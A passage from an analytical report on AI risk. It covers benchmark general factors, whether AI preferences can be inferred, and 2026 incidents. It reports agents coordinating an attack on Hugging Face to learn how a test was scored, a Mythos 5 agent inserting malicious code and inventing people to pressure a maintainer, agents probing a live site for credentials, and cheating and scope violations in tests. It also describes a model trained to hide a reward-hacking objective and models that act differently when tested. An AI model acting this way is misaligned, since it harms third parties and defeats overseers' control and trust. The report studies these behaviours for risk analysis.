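Newer studies mostly find one dominant dimension in benchmark scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, attributes the largest share of the variation to it, but used only five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cover more models and benchmarks. Zhu uses data from a July 2026 leaderboard and counts the same model at different reasoning settings separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports the smallest share of these studies. It used a more varied set of benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores.

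| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Share of variation on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (of the variation that the benchmarks share) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
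| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

According to Krakauer, a single dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on cognitive tests. By this measure, AI models have a stronger general factor than humans, whom Hassabis calls extremely general.

The comparison favors the models because they were released in different years. Height and vocabulary are closely related in a group of children aged 5 to 15, since both increase with age, but a tall 15-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* makes this point about AI, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar correction, using the variation that the benchmarks share, and the figure fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was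 too small to measure this drop precisely, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. Removing the trend also removes some real improvement in ability, because newer models are better.

A substantial general factor remains after these corrections. Krakauer thinks it is getting weaker as companies specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those from the next six months. Each figure comes from seven models and five benchmarks. With so little data, randomly shuffled scores would produce a factor accounting for more than 58% of the variation about one time in twenty. The general factor in each period is probably real, but the decline could easily be due to which models happened to be in each group.

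Krakauer also reports that once he subtracts the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the average would be close to −0.25 whether or not skills compete. This is because the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so what remains after subtracting it must add up to roughly zero. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics is still positively correlated with advanced science questions, as is school arithmetic with programming.

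Zhu also tested the single dimension by hiding each of four "economic" benchmarks and predicting its scores from the other eleven. The economic benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of tools. A simple average of the other eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. One number therefore captures most of the differences between current models on these benchmarks, and the remaining differences are real but small.

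The distance between two models is harder to measure. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Another limitation is that the index measures how well models tend to do on benchmarks, which may differ from their ability at anything else.

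### Why a general factor need not be one mechanism

The correlations don't establish that each model has a single faculty of intelligence and that better models have more of it, because very different causes can produce the same correlations.

Suppose that coding, biology and vision have nothing in common, so a developer must pay for separate data and training to improve each one. A small company spends enough to score 30% in all three, a medium-sized company 60% and a large one 90%. Scores in the three subjects are then perfectly correlated, and a single general factor accounts for all the variation. That factor reflects only the size of each company's budget, since improving in one subject did not help with the others.

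Epoch AI calls this a "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both. The history of AI contains examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. The early large language models learned to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

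Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a smaller dimension of the scores, which barely stood out from noise. Models that rank high on it are good at tasks for agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the dimension "Claudiness" because the five highest-ranking models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this did not give its models exceptional mathematical ability. Epoch AI thinks there is stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, though this is not conclusive because that training might improve other skills too.

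Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that one general ability explains why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that this could also happen if different tests draw on some of the same small abilities. If there were 100 unrelated abilities and each test drew on 60 of them at random, two tests would share 36 on average, so their scores would correlate at 36/60, or 0.6, without any general ability.

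Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, apply this criticism to AI. Factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible, but it can't rule out other explanations. They also describe a modest way to keep the general factor, which is to use it as shorthand for the correlation between scores without claiming to know what causes that correlation.

In a deep world, a more capable model would also be better at tasks nobody had trained it for, including dangerous ones, whereas in a contingent world a developer could leave out a dangerous skill by not paying to train it. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they could not have been trained on and checking whether the general factor predicts the results. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what was in the training data.

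### Uneven profiles

A general factor describes differences between models, so an ability that every model lacks can't contribute to it. If every model forgot each conversation when it ended, memory would not appear in the analysis, even if the lack of it severely limited them.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in AI models' abilities. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test gives equal weight to ten abilities drawn from a standard theory of human cognition, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

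These profiles are compatible with a strong general factor, because GPT-5 could outscore GPT-4 on nearly everything and still have the same worst weakness. They also show that an average can hide a serious weakness. A system with no marks in long-term memory and full marks in the other nine parts would score 90%, but it could not learn a job from one week to the next.

Comparing models with people makes the unevenness clearer. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human results to the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that a single scale no longer worked. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale assigns each test the same difficulty for everyone, so it can't fit both sets of results.

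The lab therefore used four scales. In late August 2026 it estimated that the best models had passed every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On tasks for agents, the models had just reached the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably overtaken the average person but not the experts. These estimates are fragile because the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores and had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were below the average person on puzzles.

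A few days later, GPT-6 Astra showed a large improvement on one kind of puzzle, the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model had scored 0.50% when the test came out in March. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two results from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

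The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, because every model gets the same software. The other result is more relevant to risk, since companies and attackers will use whatever software works best. The 37-point difference also shows that a weakness may come from the combination of a model and its software, and that better software can sometimes remove it without retraining. But success on one family of games, with tools from the model's own developer, doesn't show that the same tools would remove the model's other weaknesses.

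### Whether AGI is therefore the wrong question

The evidence supports part of Murray's claim. AI does not reach the human level at a single point, because models pass people on different skills at different times. But AI models can be compared with each other by general capability, at least as a summary of which ones do better on most benchmarks.

Even if Murray is right that no general intelligence exists, AGI could still be the right question for risk. The adaptable system that Goldfeder and colleagues want to build could learn hacking, persuasion and biological engineering, because people can do all three, and it would be no safer under a name other than AGI. Carlsmith's argument does not require general intelligence either.

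LeCun is much less worried about AI than Carlsmith is, and his reason has to do with preferences, not with whether intelligence is specialised. The Decoder quotes him as saying that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. That point would be equally relevant if intelligence were perfectly general.

The structure of intelligence affects how to watch for danger. In the earlier example of a takeover that required five skills, a system that was probably good enough at each was more likely to have them all if the skills were linked. Benchmark scores suggest that many skills are closely linked, so one index can give rough warning that several dangerous abilities are arriving together. But an average can hide that a system lacks a skill it would need to cause a catastrophe, or that it has one exceptional skill that makes a catastrophe possible. Assessing a particular threat therefore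 requires scores for the skills involved and some idea of what better software could add.

Murray's inference would also count against his own question, because agency isn't a single thing either. Chan and colleagues divide it into four characteristics, and an agent can have a lot of one and little of another. If having several dimensions made a concept useless for thinking about risk, we would have to drop "agentic" as well as "general". The lack of a single general intelligence is a good reason to stop treating AGI as an event with a date, but it doesn't show that the number of agents or their autonomy matters more than what they can do.

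## Whether the preferences of AI agents can be known

Murray's remaining claim is that people may not know, or even understand, AI agents' goals. People work out each other's goals from behaviour, but doing the same with an AI agent can be unreliable because many goals can lead to the same behaviour, and some systems behave as if they had a goal when they have none.

### One rule and three explanations

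Suppose a shop's AI agent approves every refund request under $50 and passes larger ones to a human employee. Researchers describe an agent's preferences with a reward function, R, which scores each possible action. Let R give one point to the action the agent takes and zero to the alternative. The function −R reverses the sign of every score.

| Request | What the agent does | Scores under R | Scores under −R |
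|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | Approves it | Approve 1, pass on 0 | Approve −1, pass on 0 |
| $50 or more | Passes it on | Approve 0, pass on 1 | Approve 0, pass on −1 |

An agent that always picks the action with the highest score under R will approve the small requests and pass on the large ones. An agent that always picks the action with the lowest score under −R will do the same, because −1 is lower than 0. A third agent might have no goal and just follow the $50 rule. Nobody could tell these agents apart by watching them, however many requests came in.

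Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some "planner" would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A planner is whatever turns a goal into actions. An observer therefore can't rule out any goal by watching an agent, unless they also assume something about how the agent pursues goals.

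Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions fit the behavior of even a perfectly rational agent. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the agent's priorities unchanged. Observers can remove much of the rest by watching the agent in enough different environments. But this doesn't work if the agent may be irrational, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

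That assumption also limits what the proof means for risk. Someone who knew the shop agent's complete rule could predict every refund without knowing the reason for it. The goal matters when the agent changes or meets a situation nobody has seen it in. A parent who keeps losing at chess to a five-year-old might be a terrible player trying to win or a good one trying to lose. After a month of coaching, the terrible player will start winning, while the good one will keep losing and get better at making the losses look real. Each new generation of AI models is a bit like coaching, so a forecast of what more capable agents will do depends on what they are trying to achieve.

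### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Learning methods get around the No Free Lunch theorem similarly, by assuming that the world has simple patterns. Armstrong and Mindermann tried to choose between explanations this way, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. But the three explanations of the shop agent are all about as simple as any explanation could be, because each consists of the agent's rule and a short instruction.

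A sensible account of someone's preferences is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. An account of what shoppers want has to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. For any such account, there is also an opposite one of about the same length, in which the shoppers want the reverse and are exactly as bad at getting it as the first account says they are good at getting what they want.

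As with Legg and Hutter's formula, the result depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann can only argue that reasonable languages don't work like this. Their claim that sensible accounts are longer is also a conjecture. But the mirror images show, without relying on that conjecture, that a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

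### What observers have to assume

People nevertheless agree fairly often about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

One common assumption is that an agent usually picks the option that serves its goal better, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This excludes the agent that minimises −R, because it always picks the option that serves its goal worst. Early methods for inferring goals, including Ng and Russell's, also selected the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes an empty goal that gives every action the same score. Both assumptions presuppose that the agent has a goal, so neither rules out that the shop agent is just following a rule.

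To infer an agent's preferences from its choices, an observer also needs to know what the agent believes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI models that diagnose patients. Suppose a model declares a patient ill. If it puts the chance of illness at 50%, its choice suggests that it considers a missed illness at least as bad as a false alarm. If it puts the chance at 10%, the same choice suggests that it considers a missed illness at least nine times as bad (0.9 / 0.1).

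Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about machines that try to infer human preferences. People who try to infer an AI's preferences have some advantages. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, and its developer can read every number inside it. Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), argue that a model's preferences are in this sense easier to inspect than a person's. When a choice takes one word, researchers can see how close it was by comparing the scores the model computes for each option before it answers, but a person's choice leaves no such record.

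The formal result therefore proves that an AI agent's preferences cannot be known from its behaviour without further assumptions, not that they cannot be known at all. Whether the usual assumptions suit AI models depends on whether the models choose as though they had goals.

### Coherent answers to forced choices

The best-known evidence that AI models have preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer A or B. They asked each question several times and in both orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

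They then fitted a utility model to the answers. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that a model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about an 84% chance that the model chooses x over y. The better the formula predicts choices it was not fitted to, the more the model's answers resemble those of someone with a single ranking of the outcomes.

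The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues estimated from models' answers predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also gave fewer circular answers, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' answers were circular for less than 1%. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the ranking exists inside the models and not only in their answers.

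Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, although they disliked outcomes that would give them coercive power.

Mazeika and colleagues present this as a reason for alarm, but it also poses a problem for Murray's argument. If a model has a stable ranking of outcomes and researchers can recover it by asking questions, then its preferences can be known, even though they may be bad. And if rankings become more coherent as models improve, preferences should become easier to measure.

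### The option of having no preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created some of these preferences. They gave GPT-4o pairs drawn from 11 countries and asked whose lives it would rather save. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

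Khan and colleagues tested five models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Changing only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model replied with a number or in words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them to explain their reasoning before answering significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

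The experiment on countries used one model, and Khan and colleagues didn't calculate exchange rates between lives as Mazeika and colleagues did. Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that preferences may be stable in some narrow settings. A neutral answer is weak evidence of neutrality, since developers have good reason to train a model to say that all lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues noted that GPT-4o might deny valuing some lives more than others if asked directly.

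The disagreement matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent often can't reply that it has no preference. Even a tendency too weak to call a value can have large effects if many agents share it. Suppose a company's hiring agents have to choose a million times between two equally good candidates, one from a richer country and one from a poorer country, and they pick the one from the richer country 52% of the time. Candidates from richer countries would then get 40,000 more jobs than candidates from poorer ones.

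*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in described situations. When models could give neutral answers about their abstract values, the preferences they did state correlated much better with their forced choices in the situations, presumably because the neutral answers filtered out weak preferences. But when models could also give neutral answers about the situations, many answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference" so consistently that the correlation fell to around zero or below. The measured gap between what a model endorses and what it chooses therefore depends heavily on which answers the researchers allow.

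### Models that have to do what they choose

A better test makes the model act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them start on the one they picked. Given a long and a short version of the same job, models chose the short one more often for tedious work, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative work of the same length, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, liked scientific and technical work, and disliked real estate work.

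Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are hard to explain by what developers train models to do. Companies sell AI partly to get rid of tedious work, so no developer would deliberately train a model to avoid it. This is probably the clearest evidence that models have preferences nobody chose or knew about. But these preferences were unknown because few people had looked for them. The whole experiment cost around $800 in computing fees, or about $40 per model, and a dislike of alphabetising is easy to understand.

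Almost every model preferred "leisure" questions, which Wang and colleagues had reconstructed from what models write when free to write anything. This may be because those questions were better written. An AI system composed them, whereas people had typed the others on Quora, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions. It is also unclear what a model loses by choosing badly. A person who picks the longer of two jobs loses time, but a language model doesn't seem to lose anything comparable.

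The study confirmed that more capable models make fewer circular choices, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circularity for the Quora questions. Some of the weaker models often picked an option because of its position. Without those models the correlation was −0.60, and for paid work it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reply that choosing by position is incoherent too, so those models belong in the sample. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether capable models have developed values or have only stopped choosing by position.

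Yamin and colleagues tested whether models can describe their own priorities. They gave four models medical cases and asked them to diagnose the patient as ill or not ill, or to defer. They also asked each model how it weighed missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals. Separately, they inferred those weights from the model's decisions and its estimates of the chance of illness. The table shows how often each set of weights implied the decision the model made. In the last column, the prompt also included the model's own estimate of the chance of illness.

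| Model | Weights the model reported | Weights inferred from its decisions | Inferred weights, with its estimate in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred weights had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which made their decisions easy to fit. Even so, the self-reports were poor. When GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, its own account of how it weighed these errors predicted fewer than a quarter of its decisions.

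More troublingly, the last column shows that giving a model its own estimate made its decisions more consistent but also changed the weights they implied, and the models acted as though deferring carried a larger penalty. Telling a model to adopt particular weights usually moved it in the right direction, but sometimes in the wrong one. The preferences that Yamin and colleagues measured therefore belong to the combination of a model and its prompt. An agent built on the same model with different instructions and tools might weigh the same errors differently.

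### Preferences that don't motivate

A preference ranking can also predict a model's answers without having much effect on its other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use these preferences to improve the models' work and found no reliable effect. A person who loved horses would presumably work harder if offered one. If a model doesn't, its stated love of horses may be of little use in predicting what it will do as an agent.

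*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a similar prediction with games about money and the environment. The researchers inferred each model's preferences from its answers to questions, then used them to predict its choices in the final round. They chose that round because nothing comes after it, so poor planning can't explain a bad prediction. This avoids part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, because it holds one aspect of the planner fixed. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about how much money the model would end up with.

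In all these studies, researchers write the options in ordinary language, so they can discover only preferences that ordinary language can describe. If a model cared about something that made no sense in human terms, its answers about kayaks and refunds might look random or reflect something else entirely. The studies show that models have some preferences people can understand, but they can't rule out others.

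### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If an agent fails because it wants the wrong thing, it should fail in much the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to examine whether models' failures look like the pursuit of a goal. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, divided each model's error into bias (the same mistake every time) and variance (a different result every time). They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

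Suppose three agents are each meant to pay a bill of $100. The average squared error in their payments is the square of the bias plus the variance.

| What the agent pays | Bias squared | Variance | Average squared error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| $90 or $110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| $100 or $120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

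An agent that always pays $110 might have a goal, such as pleasing the payee, while one that pays $90 or $110 at random is just unreliable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, or inconsistency among its answers. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

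Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a bad goal. They think this makes research on badly specified goals relatively more important, and they don't see it as a reason to relax.

Their results don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank kayaks above horses every time and still go wrong in a different way on each attempt at a long programming task. Inferring an agent's goals from either result is harder. Varied actions can come from fixed preferences, as when a burglar tries a different window each night. And a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question may have learned the wrong physics. The models were from 2025, and the trend may not continue in newer ones.

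The distinction between bias and variance matters for large populations of agents because copies of a model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation when their errors come from bias. When errors come from variance, the copies tend to fail at different times, like the independent agents in the earlier example of 1,000 agents. The hospital pharmacies in that example could cope with scattered failures, so Hägele and colleagues' forecast is less worrying for them.

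### Looking for a goal that somebody planted

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a hidden goal in a model. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because the program scored such recipes higher. They also trained it not to admit this goal. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data found the goal, but the team that could only send the model messages did not.

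This is encouraging for developers but less so for everyone else, because a company that rents an agent, or whose agents deal with a stranger's agents, is in the same position as the team that failed. The teams also knew they were looking for something odd, and a goal that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Developers also publish some findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos include tests of which tasks the models choose. But these tests cover only Anthropic's models and five features of a task, such as its difficulty and urgency. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

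### Three ways to be wrong about an agent

An agent that surprises its owner may have stable preferences that nobody has found, no stable preferences at all, or clear preferences that somebody specified badly. The shop's refund agent could go wrong in any of these ways.

| | Example | What more testing would achieve | How copies would tend to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable hidden preferences | It favours one supplier's customers, but only when nobody is checking | It might reveal the preference, unless the agent recognised the test | Together |
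| No stable preferences | It approves a request on Monday and rejects an identical one on Tuesday | It would show how often the agent fails | Mostly separately |
| Clear preferences, badly specified | Its owner told it to minimise complaints, so it refunds everybody | It would quickly show what was wrong with the instruction | Together |

Murray's argument, taken literally, depends on AI agents having stable hidden preferences. He thinks analysts won't be able to trace risks because they won't know what the actors in a scenario want. There is modest evidence that current models have such preferences. Wang and colleagues found preferences that developers had apparently not intended, and Yamin and colleagues found that models describe their own priorities badly. But the researchers uncovered both with tests that required fairly few resources, and they found no preference that they couldn't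 describe.

Agents without stable preferences support Murray's argument less than they seem to. An insurer doesn't know why each driver will crash but can still estimate how many will. An analyst could estimate the failure rate of erratic agents in the same way, as long as they failed independently and the world changed slowly enough for past failures to be a guide. That rate could replace the motive missing from Murray's method.

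Badly specified goals don't support the claim that agents' preferences are hard to know, because anyone who reads the instruction can see the problem. But they are enough to support much of the rest of the case about agents, including worries about their autonomy and number. The two Amazon pricing rules that drove the price of a used book into the millions had clear aims, and Chan and colleagues' recommendation system does harm by pursuing the goal its designers gave it.

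A weaker version of Murray's claim fits the evidence better. People could find out what most agents prefer, but they may not do so before putting them to work, largely because there are so many agents. Preferences can change with the prompt, so testing one model doesn't show how every agent built on it will behave. At $40 an agent, testing a million agents would cost $40 million, and owners who changed their agents' instructions would have to test them again. That is a small sum by the industry's standards, but it isn't clear who would pay it or who could make owners run the tests.

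The case for keeping the focus on general capability depends more on stable preferences. Carlsmith's power-seeking system has to pursue its objective through long plans while people try to stop it. That would be difficult for a system that changed course at random. If Hägele and colleagues are right about long tasks, their result therefore weakens Carlsmith's argument more than it weakens Murray's. But an agent that fails erratically on today's hardest tasks may do them reliably in a later version, as happened with the easy questions when models grew larger.

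## What the incidents of 2026 say about number, autonomy and capability

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 kept working on one problem for several days. Agents that changed course at random could hardly have done this. There were hundreds of them, running largely unsupervised on advanced models, so each side in the dispute can cite the attack as evidence. To find out which of these features mattered, researchers need incidents in which one was missing, or experiments that vary one at a time.

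### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. On July 7 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and let many of them run for several days. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

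Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing the test themselves to run experiments whose results would help the others. They also organised themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the messages and from records of the agents' reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, though an outsider might have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. The agents were worried about a check that OpenAI had not implemented. Nobody had predicted this motive, which partly supports Murray. But people could work it out afterwards, and wanting to pass a test is easy to understand.

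Some agents refused to join. War on the Rocks, a website about defence and security, reports that one of them called the project "clearly infrastructure hacking". Refusals were probably uncommon, because more than 90% of the agents on the message board took part at the height of the attack. The other 500 or so agents that used the board at some point did not necessarily object.

Launching so many agents made a rare discovery likely. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to reach the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with 100 agents and about 86% with 20,000. Once one has succeeded, others can join with little effort and divide the work. But the number of agents may not explain why they cooperated. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

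### The limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, supplied the data and could redact anything that wasn't public. That period excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

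The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra says the investigators don't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm this. Wijk and colleagues also warn that the AI summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. This affects any argument about the number of agents, because much of the evidence of coordination came through those summaries.

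### Incidents with fewer agents

On July 28 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its tests. *Incident Report* describes the test, a hacking exercise that AISI had run 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

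Most of these actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance prevented it where no technical barrier would have.

Mythos 5 acted outside the rules in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%, and the other five models in none of 44. If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this and the runs were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance of Sol accounting for one or none of the ten runs. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

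Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during the company's own misconfigured tests, which went back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. As far as is known, none of these breaches took hundreds of agents.

A case from October involved an intermediate number of agents. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language summary of a BleepingComputer report, a company called Trajectory Labs tested how agents would handle an impossible task by asking them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly telling them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark involved, for administrators' credentials. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4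 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

Serious misconduct therefore doesn't require a thousand agents, or even a group. Numbers could still affect how far an attack gets and how hard it is to stop. Murray's question also leaves out that, across the incidents, agents often had, or believed they had, no way to complete their task within the rules. Hugging Face's attackers mostly began with impossible tasks, Trajectory Labs set one on purpose, and AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts so that agents wrongly believed they had to exceed the intended scope. An impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to look for a way around the rules. This doesn't fully explain the misconduct, since AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to succeed within the rules.

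### Changing the model

Some tests compare models without changing the number of agents. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports one set of AISI hacking tests in which every model sometimes tried to cheat. AISI counted any prohibited or out-of-scope action toward the goal as cheating. In September, The Next Web reported another set, in which AISI switched off OpenAI's misuse filters and placed agents in a complete simulation. AISI counted how often the agents carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, even though nobody had asked for one and the targets were off limits. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed a test to see whether models given hard or impossible tasks would exceed their authorised scope.

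| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% |
| AISI's 122 runs | Runs with unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 3% | Claude Mythos 5, 21% |
| AISI's simulation | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test | Cases in which the model exceeded its authorised scope | 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |

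In AISI's simulation, Astra, the newer and more capable model, completed attacks much more often than Sol. This is consistent with the view that capability drives harm, but completing an attack takes both the inclination to try and the skill to succeed. Suppose both models tried in 32% of runs. If Sol succeeded in 20% of its attempts and Astra in 90%, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs. Astra would then be more dangerous without being more inclined to break the rules. The same results could arise if both models always succeeded and Astra tried more often.

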